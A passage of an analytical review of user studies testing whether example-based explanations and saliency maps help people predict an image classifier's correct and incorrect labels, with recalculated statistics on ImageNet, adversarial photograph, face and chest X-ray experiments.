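Any score needs a baseline from people who saw no examples. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, for explanations in general, that a predictor's accuracy with an explanation doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Yang and colleagues used a separate group of participants as the baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead has the same predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. This removes differences between people, but the second answer also benefits from a second look at the question.

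Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, followed the two-step procedure with 28 people. They told participants to predict a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no questions rather than give their own. With the robot's explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants' sense of having understood is a poor substitute for measuring their predictions. Baer and colleagues similarly found that people's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

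The experiment also needs a group that sees randomly chosen examples, to separate the effect of selecting examples from the effect of seeing any examples. This is especially important when the experimenter hides the category names. In some versions of the barn experiment, the labels were "Category A" and "Category B", and participants could work out which one meant barns from any four photographs. Poché and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced category names with codes. The "explanation" that scored highest showed only which category each code stood for, and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

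Some participants should also see examples that the learner model predicts will mislead them. Yang, Folke and Shafto regard this as a key test of a learner model. If the model is accurate, example sets with high simulated fidelity should improve people's predictions, and sets with low simulated fidelity should make them worse. An experiment with only helpful sets can't distinguish an accurate learner model from one that gives every set a high score.

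Explanations can do unintended harm. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own behaviour, using other language models as the predictors. Explanations from models specially trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. These explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. Although the predictors were not people, the result is a reason to analyse participants with different levels of knowledge separately.

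Finally, a study should ask participants for their own judgement of each image, because their predictions of the model's labels alone do not reveal it. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified short texts themselves without an explanation, and then predicted the model's labels with one. But the researchers chose sets of 20 texts on which the models were 80 to 90% accurate, so each set contained only two to four errors. A single answer therefore changes specificity by at least 25 percentage points.

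People's own judgements also show where an explanation could improve their predictions of the classifier. Yang, Folke and Shafto point out that an explanation can't measurably improve a belief that is already correct. Someone who expects the classifier to label every barn "Barn" will be right about every correctly labelled barn before the lesson starts.

Yang and colleagues did not collect these judgements in the barn experiment, so they estimated participants' accuracy partly from the predictions of the group without explanations, reasoning that people project their beliefs onto the classifier. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because they inferred the projection from those same predictions.

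Their results on "first-order accuracy", meaning accuracy about the image itself, don't reveal what participants thought the photograph showed either. When the classifier is wrong, the two options are its label and the true one, so every prediction that matches the classifier fails to match the truth. A fall in accuracy on these trials is therefore the same result as a rise in specificity.

### How to test for adoption

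The measure of success depends on the purpose of the explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto distinguish between auditing an AI system and working with one. They assume that an auditor knows the truth and needs to predict the system. A person who works with the system may know less than it does, so the explanation should also bring them closer to the truth. Here, adopting the model's label is useful when the label is right and harmful when it is wrong, so a study has to report adoption of correct and incorrect labels separately.

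To test whether people have adopted the model's classifications, the experimenter has to ask them what the photograph shows rather than what the robot will say. Participants should answer without seeing the examples, the saliency maps or the model's label. Paying them for correctly identifying what the photograph shows would make it clearer that the question is no longer about the robot.

Participants also need to answer before the lesson, because someone who calls a barn a flagpole afterwards, as the model does, may have thought so all along. The relevant figure is the share of model errors for which people give the true label before the lesson and the model's label after it. Some people change their answers for no particular reason, so a control group that sees no teaching set also has to answer twice. If 12% of initially correct answers change to the model's label after teaching and 5%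 change to it without teaching, the best estimate of the effect is 7 percentage points.

Testing participants on new images shows how far the change in their answers extends. A participant who repeats the wrong answer for the same barn may only be remembering it. If they start labeling other barns with weathervanes as flagpoles, they have learned the classifier's mistaken rule. This is more plausible for categories that people barely know, such as two breeds of terrier, than for barns. The new images should therefore cover both familiar and unfamiliar categories and include some images that the classifier labels correctly.

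Testing people a day or a week later would show whether the change lasts. Right after answering 150 questions about a robot, people may out of habit keep answering as the robot would, which could look like a change of belief.

The order of the questions may affect the answers, and no single design removes this problem. Asking people for their own view first may remind them that the robot could see things differently, which would reduce projection and make the examples look less effective. Asking them to predict the robot's classification first may influence their own judgement. Researchers can avoid these order effects by randomly assigning people who have seen the same teaching sets to answer only one of the two questions. They can then measure average rates of prediction and adoption, but they can't tell whether the people who predict an error are the same ones who come to believe it.

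## The ImageNet experiment: predicting a classifier's right and wrong labels

The barn trial comes from an experiment in which 631 people each predicted how a classifier had labelled 150 photographs. The classifier had labelled 50 of them correctly and 100 wrongly. Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, gave them $2.50 each for about 15 minutes' work, and excluded 25 who spent less than a second per trial.

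The classifier was built on ResNet-50, a network that was already several years old in 2021. It could only choose a label from a fixed list, and the researchers had made it less accurate by replacing its final layer. Many AI systems now accept text as well as images and answer in sentences, and the experiment offers no direct evidence about how well people predict these systems.

The photographs were also unrepresentative of the classifier's work. Yang and colleagues began with 100 categories. A quarter were among those the classifier labelled most accurately, a quarter were among those it labelled least accurately, and the rest were categories it tended to confuse with these. They took the photographs from the training data, so the classifier made all 100 errors on images it had been trained on with their true labels.

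### Fifteen versions of the task

Each participant saw one of 15 versions, which differed in their category names, examples and saliency maps. The two options had either their real names, such as "Barn" and "Flagpole", or the names "Category A" and "Category B". The photograph appeared alone, with four helpful examples (simulated fidelity above 0.8), or with four "random" ones (simulated fidelity spread evenly from 0 to 1). The images had no saliency maps, maps coloured from red for the most important pixels to blue for the least, or maps that blurred the unimportant parts. Participants who saw the generic names always got examples, because without them they could only have guessed.

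The coloured and blurred maps had almost the same effect, so Yang and colleagues combined them in their main analysis. The 12 groups that saw examples had 33 to 38 members each, and the three that saw none had 65 to 76.

Everyone shown helpful examples saw the same 150 trials, each person in a different order, and everyone shown random examples saw another set of 150. Together the two sets contained 167 different pairings of categories, so their trials could not all have matched. Some of the difference between helpful and random examples could therefore come from one set having easier choices. The researchers adjusted for how familiar the categories were and how accurately the classifier labelled them, which should remove part of this problem.

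### Full explanation against no explanation

The main comparison is between people who saw only the photograph and the two category names and people who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | People | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 | 49.8% (48.8–50.8) | 85.3% (83.1–87.2) | 32.5% (31.0–34.1) |
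| Full explanation | 66 | 55.0% (52.6–57.5) | 78.9% (71.6–84.8) | 44.0% (39.7–48.4) |

All three differences are statistically significant. On average, participants who saw the full explanation predicted about 11 more of the 100 errors and about 3 fewer of the 50 correct labels.

The group without an explanation scored no better than chance overall, but its members usually expected the classifier to be right. The published means imply that they chose the true label in about 73% of trials, although the classifier chose it in only 33%. This is the basic evidence for belief projection. It is strong evidence that people predict the classifier's label from what they see in the photograph, but weaker evidence about why they do so, because trust in the classifier would lead to the same choices. The instructions said that the robot "sometimes makes mistakes", which few people would take to mean that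 it was wrong in two-thirds of trials.

The participants' specificity was also well above zero, the value that pure projection would have given. Some participants probably chose the classifier's wrong label because they did not know what the photograph showed, and others because they suspected that the classifier had made a mistake.

Yang and colleagues call this comparison "a generous test" of Bayesian teaching, but a necessary one. It is generous because the group given explanations received two additional things at once, and the gain could come from either.

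### Examples and saliency maps separately

The researchers used logistic regression on the predictions from all 15 groups to separate the effects of the ingredients. The regression estimates how much each ingredient multiplies the odds that a participant names the classifier's label, with the others held constant. Doubling the odds, for example, raises a probability of 33% to 50%. The table gives these multipliers, calculated from the published coefficients. In the last two rows, the multiplier is for a change from 0 to 1 on the scale.

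| Comparison | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, against none | × 0.57 | × 1.54 |
| Any examples, against none | × 0.88 (not significant) | × 1.02 (not significant) |
| Helpful examples, against random | × 2.16 | × 1.06 (p = 0.08) |
| Real category names, against "A" and "B" | × 1.27 | × 1.07 |
| Simulated fidelity of the examples | × 2.16 | × 0.99 (not significant) |
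| Familiarity of the categories | × 3.00 | × 0.40 |

The gain on errors came with the saliency maps. Multiplying the odds by 1.54 would raise specificity from 32.5% in the group without explanations to about 43%, nearly all of the rise to 44.0%. Helpful examples added little or nothing. They improved performance on errors by one or two percentage points more than random ones, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

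On correct labels, the choice of examples mattered much more. The odds of a right prediction were more than twice as high with helpful examples as with random ones, yet examples as a whole were no better than no examples. About as many people saw helpful examples (209) as random ones (210), so the overall figure is roughly the average of the two. On that basis, helpful examples would raise sensitivity from the unexplained group's 85% to about 88%, and random ones would lower it to about 78%. These estimates are rough because they combine coefficients from separate regressions. They suggest that helpful examples did better mostly because random ones did harm. The learner model had rated many of the random sets as misleading. Yang and colleagues conclude that examples "have to be carefully selected to be beneficial", though careful selection may mainly have avoided harm.

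The row on simulated fidelity bears most directly on whether Bayesian teaching can teach a classifier's errors. If the learner model is accurate, participants should name the classifier's label more often when this score is high. The score predicted participants' answers well on photographs the classifier got right, but did not significantly predict them on photographs it got wrong (p = 0.89).

The estimate for errors understates the uncertainty about other photographs. Taken literally, it rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point across the whole scale, but the regressions allow only for differences between participants, not between photographs, and there were at most 200 distinct trials with errors. The uncertainty is also understated in every other row that compares different trials, including the results on correct labels.

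In their discussion, Yang and colleagues write that their program "knows which explanations will improve predictions about the AI" and which are problematic. Their analysis supports this only for correct labels, as they acknowledge when describing the regression. They add that incorrect judgements seem harder to teach, "at least in this context".

People's reliance on what they can see cannot fully explain why four photographs failed to persuade them that, say, a robot took a barn for a flagpole. When the classifier was right, misleading examples did apparently move people away from the true label, so examples should have been able to do the same when it was wrong. The difference may arise because the learner model measures similarity using the classifier's own features. When the classifier mislabels a photograph, those features are probably a poor guide to what people find similar, so examples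 that the model predicted would be persuasive may have seemed irrelevant to participants.

### Which examples people preferred

In a second study by Yang and colleagues, 74 participants each saw a photograph, a category name, and two pairs of teaching examples from that category, and chose the pair they thought had influenced the classifier more. One pair was always helpful according to the learner model. The other was drawn at random from the category for half the participants, and came from a set with a simulated fidelity below 0.2 for the rest.

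Participants chose the helpful pair over the blind draw 53.1% of the time (confidence interval 51.1 to 55.0%) and over the unhelpful pair 64.1% of the time (61.7 to 66.6%). The preference was stronger when the categories were unfamiliar.

People can often tell a helpful pair of examples from a misleading one, but they can barely tell it from an ordinary one. This agrees with the estimate that poor examples hurt more than good examples help. The study is weak evidence that the examples explain anything, because a participant could favour the helpful pair just because it looks more like the photograph, without any idea of how the classifier would label it. The researchers also did not report separate results for photographs that the classifier had got wrong.

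### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

In a separate study, seven raters looked at the pairs of categories and said whether they thought they could match the names to the images. A pair's familiarity score is the share of raters who said yes. A pair such as barn and flagpole presumably scores near the top, and a pair of terrier breeds near the bottom.

When all seven raters found a pair familiar, rather than none, participants' odds of predicting the classifier's label were three times as high if the label was right and 60% lower if it was wrong. Belief projection implies this pattern, and random guessing or inattention would not produce it, so it is better evidence for projection than the gap between sensitivity and specificity alone. However, participants who simply trusted the classifier on easy images would also produce it.

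When people saw a saliency map, familiarity with the categories helped them less when the classifier was right and hurt them less when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that people need to know the categories to notice when a map highlights the wrong thing, such as a weathervane instead of a barn. They also mention maps that highlight an ambiguous feature, such as thin metal strips, which occur on both electric fans and buckles.

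Examples also weakened the effects of familiarity. When the classifier was right, examples improved people's predictions for unfamiliar categories and worsened them for familiar ones. When it was wrong, examples improved predictions for familiar categories but made people less likely to anticipate errors in unfamiliar ones, which counts against using examples to teach errors.

The likely reason is that the examples taught people about dogs. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier has a better idea of which breed is in the photograph after seeing two of each, and predicts that the classifier will name that breed. This raises their score if the classifier was right and lowers it if the classifier was wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest the first part of this explanation, writing that examples may help people form "a working representation of the unfamiliar categories".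 When the classifier was wrong, this means participants were still projecting their own beliefs onto it, now better informed, although the method was supposed to move them away from projecting.

This analysis combines helpful and random examples, so it does not show what helpful examples alone would do. Also, about half of the people who saw examples saw "Category A" and "Category B" instead of the category names, while everyone without examples saw the names. Knowing a word such as "flagpole" is less useful when the word isn't shown, so the missing names may explain some of the weaker effect of familiarity among people with examples.

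### Better at spotting errors, or more suspicious?

Yang and colleagues describe the rise in specificity in two ways. They write that the explanations made participants "better at spotting the AI's errors" and, elsewhere, that the group given explanations showed "greater vigilance". Only the first description implies that participants could tell which photographs the classifier had got wrong. The figures that follow are simple checks calculated from the published means, not results that the researchers report.

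Even with the full explanation, specificity was 44.0% (upper confidence limit 48.4%), so participants predicted the true label for most of the photographs that the classifier got wrong. Tossing a coin would have predicted more of the errors but lowered sensitivity to 50%. Participants who saw the explanation predicted an error in about 36% of all trials, compared with 27% for those who saw none, while the classifier was wrong in 67%.

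The measure d′, which separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to suspect them, barely changed:

no explanation: d′ = z(0.325) − z(0.147) = −0.45 + 1.05 ≈ 0.60

full explanation: d′ = z(0.440) − z(0.211) = −0.15 + 0.80 ≈ 0.65

False alarms rose from 14.7% to 21.1%. With that rise and d′ unchanged at 0.60, specificity would have reached 41.8%. Greater suspicion of every photograph would therefore account for about four fifths of the 11.4-point gain. At most, the remaining two points or so reflect a better ability to tell errors from correct labels.

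The regression on saliency maps is consistent with this. The maps multiplied the odds that a participant would predict an error by a similar factor whether the classifier was wrong (1.54) or right (1.75).

The group without an explanation had a d′ of 0.60 although its members had learned nothing about this classifier. Most of that probably comes from the difficulty of the images, since Yang and colleagues found that participants and the network tended to have trouble with the same categories. The absolute values of d′ are therefore a poor measure of what people knew about the classifier, and the change between groups is more useful. Even the change may be slightly too small, because pooling people with different thresholds gives a lower d′ than the individuals have, and the group with explanations varied more. Calculating d′ for each participant would show whether pooling had reduced the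 change.

The last check concerns how often the classifier is right. The explanation gained 11.4 points on errors and lost 6.4 points on correct labels. If a is the share of cases that the classifier gets right, the two cancel out when

6.4 × a = 11.4 × (1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.64

If the classifier were right more than about 64% of the time, the explanation would lower fidelity, assuming sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, people would predict 80.0% of its labels without an explanation and 75.4% with one. The improvement from 49.8% to 55.0% therefore depends on the high share of wrong labels in the test, which was two thirds.

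The explanation may still be useful despite its lower fidelity. In 1,000 cases with 100 errors, people who saw it would anticipate about 11 more errors and raise about 57 more false alarms, or about five for each additional error anticipated. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for someone reviewing medical images but not for someone sorting holiday photographs. Telling people to be more suspicious might achieve much the same thing without any examples or maps, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

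### Whether the explanations reduced belief projection

Yang and colleagues conclude that people predict the classifier's labels by projecting their own beliefs onto it, and that the explanations improve these predictions by reducing that projection. They consider the weaker effect of familiarity the strongest evidence, because it shows that people anticipate mistakes on images they find easy themselves.

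Indiscriminate suspicion would also weaken the effect of familiarity. For example, a participant might pick the true label for 95% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, then become wary after seeing the maps and reverse one answer in ten at random. They would now pick the true label for 86% of familiar images and still 50% of unfamiliar ones. Familiarity would matter less, and they would catch more of the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, but they would not know which images the classifier had mislabeled.

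The results support the claim that explanations reduced projection, meaning that people's predictions depended less on their own view of the photograph. All the comparisons with saliency maps agree on this. Instead of projecting, participants mostly had a general expectation that the classifier might be wrong, but to learn a classifier's errors, a person also has to know when to expect them. The reduction in projection came mainly from the maps, which involve no model of the person, and much less from the selected examples.

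Yang and colleagues compared helpful examples with random ones, but they did not compare the classifier's saliency maps with uninformative ones. If a meaningless overlay had raised specificity just as much, the gain would have come from making the classifier look strange. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments that did include such a control, a map of an image's visually prominent parts, computed without the classifier. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately with this map than with no map. In a scenario where prior knowledge could affect the scores, the researchers also showed equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly labelled images, so participants could not raise their scores by doubting labels indiscriminately.

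### Repetitions and related studies

No one appears to have published a replication of the full experiment with a newer classifier. The closest study, *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), comes from the same group and again uses ResNet-50, but it tested saliency maps without examples. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants predicted the network's labels for 89 photographs, of which it had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. The analysis included 41 participants who saw no explanation and 46 who saw the maps.

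Participants who saw no explanation expected the network to give the true label in 73% of trials, the same figure as in the 2021 experiment. The maps raised fidelity by 14 percentage points on errors and lowered it by about three points on correct labels. This is a better trade-off than in 2021: by the same calculation as before, the maps would lower overall fidelity only if the network were right more than about 82% of the time. If people had started from the sensitivity and specificity of the 2021 control group, these changes would raise d′ from 0.60 to about 0.84, so saliency maps may do more than make people generally more suspicious of the network's labels. However, the estimate of the three-point drop is based on only 30 photographs, and the maps lowered fidelity on 33 of the 89.

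The 2022 paper also judges the earlier learner model less favourably, reporting that its predictions "only weakly correlate with the human data". This is consistent with the model's score being informative for only a third of the trials.

Rong and colleagues compared Bayesian teaching with their own method, using traffic signs as well as birds. All 100 participants saw examples selected by one method or the other. No group went without examples, so the study can't show whether Bayesian teaching helped.

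An independent group at Johns Hopkins University tested a simpler kind of example. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as being about baseball. There were three rounds of 20 photographs, with feedback after each one, and the classifier labelled 14 correctly in every round. In the second and third rounds, one group also saw the four photographs closest to the target image according to the classifier's features. The selection method did not simulate what a person would infer from these examples.

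In the last round, this group predicted 14.3 of the 20 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 in the group that saw only the target images. People did better when more of the four neighbours belonged to the category the classifier would name, so they evidently used the neighbours. Glasgow and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from predicting the classifier's errors.

Participants also said what they thought each photograph showed, and the group without neighbours recognised 98% of the images. If they had used belief projection consistently, always predicting that the classifier would agree with them, they would have scored just under 14. They scored 12.8 because they often expected errors on the wrong images, even after 40 trials with feedback. The group with neighbours scored 14.3, only slightly above the score for consistent belief projection.

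## Experiments with faces, misleading photographs and chest X-rays

In the ImageNet experiment, selected examples barely helped people predict the classifier's errors. The same Rutgers University research group published three other experiments with Bayesian teaching. In one, examples helped people predict the classifier's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct labels.

### Children's faces

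The earliest of the three experiments, by Vong and colleagues, used photographs of children, each showing one of six emotions. The researchers told 105 people that a robot had learned to sort faces into categories and would provide helpful examples of what it had learned. In each of 120 trials, participants saw one face beside two rows of three others, marked "Category A" and "Category B", and said which category the robot would choose for the single face. The researchers did not tell them that the categories were emotions and gave them no feedback.

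One group saw the sets of three faces that the learner model rated highest, another saw random sets, and a third saw the sets it rated lowest. Participants' answers matched the classifier's label 72.5% of the time with the best sets, 69.3% with random ones and 66.6% with the worst. The trend is statistically significant (p = 0.013) but small. The gap between the best and worst sets is 5.9 points, or about five faces in a test of 88. Based on the published statistical test, the gap could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 11 points.

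Because the categories had no names, the experiment had no group without examples. Even the worst sets let many participants work out that A was, say, anger and B surprise, so most of what people learned probably came from seeing any examples at all. Selecting the examples well, rather than at random, added about three points.

The experiment provides very little evidence about whether people reproduce the classifier's errors. Each trial offered two categories, the child's actual emotion and one other emotion picked at random. The classifier mislabelled the face in 42 of the 120 trials. In 32 of those, it chose one of the four emotions that were not on offer, so neither answer matched its label, and Vong and colleagues removed these trials from the analysis. The remaining 88 trials included 78 correct classifications and only 10 errors, and the overall percentages combine the two.

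A participant who recognised every emotion and expected the robot to do the same would have scored 89%. Participants averaged far less, either because the expressions were hard to read or because some people did not realise that the categories were emotions, which would have made it hard to project their own judgement onto the robot. Vong and colleagues nevertheless suspect that people's existing ideas about emotions limited the effect of the examples, and they recommend trying topics that people know less about.

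For each face and each group, they also compared the probability that the learner model would give the classifier's label with the share of participants who gave it. The correlation was 0.49, so the model accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that share. Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with the examples, because a broad smile is easy for people to categorize correctly whichever faces appear beside it, and it may be easy for the learner model too. Comparing the same face across the three groups would isolate the effect of the examples, but the published correlation pools all the faces.

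### Photographs that people recognise and classifiers do not

For their first experiment, Folke and colleagues wanted photographs on which people and classifiers disagree as much as possible, so they used natural adversarial images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues had assembled a large collection of these for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021) by selecting real photographs that classifiers got wrong. They reported that DenseNet-121, a widely used network at the time, labelled only about 2% of them correctly. They also found that better network designs improved the results, so a newer classifier would probably make fewer and different errors on these photographs.

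Participants predicted the labels that the target model, an unmodified ResNet-50, had given to 89 photographs. The model had labelled 30 ordinary photographs correctly and had mislabelled 29 ordinary and 30 adversarial ones. For example, it had labelled an ordinary photograph of an accordion "vacuum" and an adversarial one "breastplate". As in the ImageNet experiment, participants chose between two labels, one of which was always the true label. Folke and colleagues randomly assigned 160 people to four groups of 40. One group saw only the photograph, and the others also saw four selected examples, saliency maps, or both.

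The results are coefficients from a logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. For an adversarial photograph with no explanation, the log-odds of predicting the network's label were −1.06, a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.06), or 26%. Examples raised the log-odds by 0.46 to −0.60, or 35%. Converting all the coefficients this way gives the following approximate probabilities.

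| Shown with the photograph | Adversarial errors | Ordinary errors | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

These figures describe a typical participant and a typical category, and averages over everyone would be somewhat closer to 50%. The conversion implies that people without an explanation chose the true label about 81% of the time, but the observed figure was 73% in the 2022 study of saliency maps by Yang and colleagues, which used photographs selected in the same way. The differences between rows may therefore be a little too large.

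Examples did help people anticipate adversarial errors, by about 10 percentage points, and the effect is statistically significant. Maps helped more than twice as much, with an effect of 1.01 in log-odds against 0.46 for examples (a ratio of 2.2), or about 23 percentage points against 10 (a ratio of 2.4). Folke and colleagues write that the improvement was "about four times larger" with maps, but their coefficients don't support that. Averages of the raw answers could give a slightly different ratio, but they would have to differ a great deal from the regression to reach four.

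The examples helped only participants who had no maps. Participants who saw both did slightly worse on the model's errors than those who saw maps alone, and clearly worse on its correct labels (88% against 95%). Adding examples to maps appears not to help on any of the three kinds of photograph.

Even without maps, the gain on errors came with a similar loss on correct labels, from 97% to 88%. This suggests that the examples made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. For adversarial errors and correct labels together, the converted probabilities give a d′ of about 1.3 with no explanation, 0.8 with examples and 1.6 with maps. By this measure, examples made people worse at telling the network's errors from its correct labels. The exact values are unreliable because a small change in a percentage as high as 97% changes d′ a lot, but the decline with examples is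 large and also appears with ordinary errors in place of adversarial ones.

With gains and losses of this size, examples would lower a person's overall fidelity if the classifier is right more than about half the time. Maps would lower it only if the classifier is right more than about 90% of the time.

Maps plausibly work well on adversarial photographs because they can show that the network's answer was not based on the object. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes an inspection of 100 photographs from the same collection, using a related network and a different kind of map. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted area did not overlap the object at all. In one case, the network called a stingray a volcano, largely because of what surrounded it. A map that does not highlight the stingray gives people an obvious reason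 to doubt that the network answered "stingray", while four pictures of stingrays and volcanoes give no such direct sign.

The evidence is mixed on whether maps reveal adversarial errors better than ordinary ones. Folke and colleagues found a significantly smaller benefit on ordinary errors (p < 0.05). But Yang and colleagues report no clear difference in pilot work for their 2022 study, and they analysed both kinds of error together.

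Not all saliency maps help people predict a network's output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested maps made by a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Participants learned about some of the image features that the network was sensitive to, but the maps gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. The Rutgers experiments set an easier task, because each map came from the same photograph whose label participants had to predict.

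### Chest X-rays

Most participants in the photograph experiments could see the right label, but those in the X-ray experiment by Folke and colleagues could not be so sure. The X-ray participants were seven radiology residents, with an average of three years' experience, and one medical student. The target model was AlbuNet, the pneumothorax classifier.

In the prediction task, each participant predicted AlbuNet's diagnoses of eight X-rays. AlbuNet had diagnosed four correctly and four wrongly, with two false alarms and two missed cases. For each X-ray, participants first gave their own diagnosis on a scale from certain absence to certain presence. They then saw the four examples, two of which AlbuNet had misdiagnosed. Each example came with the true diagnosis, AlbuNet's diagnosis, its estimated probability and a saliency map. Finally, participants saw a saliency map for the original X-ray,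 predicted AlbuNet's diagnosis and learned whether they were right.

On average, participants predicted six of AlbuNet's eight diagnoses, and everyone predicted between five and seven. Guessing would give an average of four, and so would diagnosing every X-ray correctly and assuming that AlbuNet agreed. Only four of the diagnoses were correct, so participants must also have predicted at least two of the four wrong ones on average, which means their specificity was at least 50%. People who saw the full explanation in the ImageNet experiment reached only 44%.

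The examples can't be credited with this result. Every participant saw them, so there was no group without examples to compare with, and the result rests on 64 predictions by eight people. A bigger problem is that the map of the X-ray itself displayed the pixel probabilities from which AlbuNet computes its diagnosis, so a participant who saw a large bright patch could predict a positive diagnosis without looking at any examples.

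The examples could still have taught participants how large and how bright a patch has to be, which is close to what the learner model had to learn from the examples. The feedback could have taught them the same thing, although eight trials give little opportunity to learn. A group with maps and feedback but no examples would have shown whether the examples contributed anything.

Participants had given their own diagnoses first, so Folke and colleagues could check whether they were only projecting those diagnoses onto AlbuNet. With participants' own diagnoses held constant, their predictions still followed AlbuNet's actual diagnosis. This is better evidence against pure projection than the ImageNet experiment could provide, but it does not separate the effect of the examples from that of the saliency map.

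The analysis also found that participants' own diagnoses influenced their predictions when AlbuNet's diagnosis was positive (0.37 points on the prediction scale for each point on their own diagnosis scale, 95% credible interval 0.10 to 0.64) but had no measurable influence when it was negative. This result does not support Folke and colleagues' interpretation that participants relied on their own diagnoses when the AI was correct but not when it was wrong, because the analysis compared positive with negative diagnoses, and half of each were correct. It remains unknown whether these doctors relied less on their own diagnoses when AlbuNet was wrong.

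### Certifying the AI system

After the prediction task, the participants saw another 16 X-rays, now with AlbuNet's diagnosis displayed. For each one, they said whether they would certify the AI for similar images. Eight X-rays came with only a saliency map, and the other eight with a map and four examples. The researchers had paired the X-rays by AlbuNet's diagnosis, whether it was correct, and visual similarity, then randomly split each pair between the two conditions. This part of the experiment therefore does test what the examples added.

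| AlbuNet's diagnosis | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 18 |
| Wrong | 25 | 39 |

Participants certified AlbuNet in 72% of the cases it got right and 39% of those it got wrong. Folke and colleagues describe this as appropriate trust. But certification rates did not differ reliably between X-rays shown with examples and those shown without. With about 32 decisions in each combination of condition and correctness, the test could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

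Participants mostly certified AlbuNet when they agreed with its diagnosis. This is enough to produce the pattern in the table, even without any understanding of AlbuNet, because a doctor who is right more often than not will agree more often with correct diagnoses. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a wrong diagnosis, they gave agreement with it as a reason. Folke and colleagues conclude that the participants had made the same mistake. That is plausible, because the participants found these X-rays difficult. In the first task, their ratings were only 21 points higher on the 100-point scale when a pneumothorax was present than when it was absent. But in the certification task they saw AlbuNet's diagnosis before giving their own opinion, so some may have agreed because of it.

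A few comments suggest that participants had learned which kinds of case AlbuNet handles badly. They sometimes declined to certify it even though they thought its diagnosis was right, for instance because it had done badly on a type of case such as lungs with previous surgery. Knowing a system's weaknesses is more useful than predicting its diagnosis for one image, but none of the fidelity scores in these experiments measures that knowledge. The comments are too few to show whether participants learned this from the examples, or whether what they learned was correct.

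### Why examples helped with errors in one experiment

The experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the gain in the adversarial experiment to any one difference.

| Experiment | What participants knew | Labels on the examples | Errors in the test | Groups that show the effect of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Emotions, but not that these were the categories | The model's | 10 of 88 | Random and unhelpful examples |
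| ImageNet | Some categories well, others hardly at all | Probably the true ones | 100 of 150 | No examples, random examples |
| Adversarial photographs | Nearly all the categories | Probably the true ones | 59 of 89 | No examples |
| X-rays | Medicine, but often not the right diagnosis | The model's, with the truth alongside | 4 of 8 | None for prediction |

Only the ImageNet and adversarial experiments provide much evidence on whether examples help people predict the classifier's errors. Both used a forced choice, though no feedback is mentioned for the adversarial experiment. In both, two thirds of the classifier's labels were wrong, and the labels on the examples were probably correct. These similarities can't explain why examples multiplied the odds of predicting an error by 1.6 for adversarial photographs but by only 1.02 in the ImageNet experiment.

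Prior knowledge is a more plausible explanation. In the ImageNet experiment, examples improved predictions of errors for familiar categories but worsened them for unfamiliar ones. For correct labels, examples worsened predictions for familiar categories and improved them for unfamiliar ones. Participants in the adversarial experiment seem to have recognised nearly everything, since they correctly predicted 97% of the correct labels without any explanation. The gain on errors and the loss on correct labels both match the ImageNet results for familiar categories.

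Saliency maps probably account for some of the difference too. The figure of 1.02 is an average over everyone who saw examples in the ImageNet experiment, and about two thirds of them also saw maps. In the adversarial experiment, the coefficients for ordinary errors imply that examples multiplied the odds by about 1.25 for people without maps and by about 0.82 for people with them. Averaging these effects in log-odds, weighted by the ImageNet proportions, gives about 0.94, not far from 1.02. The two experiments' results may therefore be much more consistent than their headline figures make them appear.

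The two experiments also used different photographs. In the adversarial experiment, 30 of the 59 errors were on adversarial images, while the ImageNet experiment had no adversarial images. Examples helped more with errors on adversarial images than with errors on ordinary ones, but that difference is not statistically significant, so the adversarial images may not explain much about why the two experiments had different results.

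Under all of these explanations, the selection of the examples matters little. Folke and colleagues did not test random examples on the adversarial photographs. Yang and colleagues did compare selected and random examples in the ImageNet experiment, and the selected ones were barely better at conveying errors. Perhaps any four photographs from two categories remind people that the classifier could have chosen either category, which would make them more suspicious of both correct and incorrect labels.

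No one appears to have repeated any of the three experiments with a newer classifier and new teaching sets. More recent work on other kinds of examples has found somewhat similar results. *EPIC* (2025) explains a classifier's label by showing prototypes, image parts that are typical of what the network responds to. In a user study with ImageNet photographs and pictures of birds, participants were confident about the classifier's correct labels but had trouble identifying the wrong ones. However, they were judging whether a label they could see was right, not predicting one they hadn't seen. The most useful next experiment on whether Bayesian teaching can convey errors would show people familiar objects without saliency maps and compare selected examples with random ones.

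## When the learner model does not match the person

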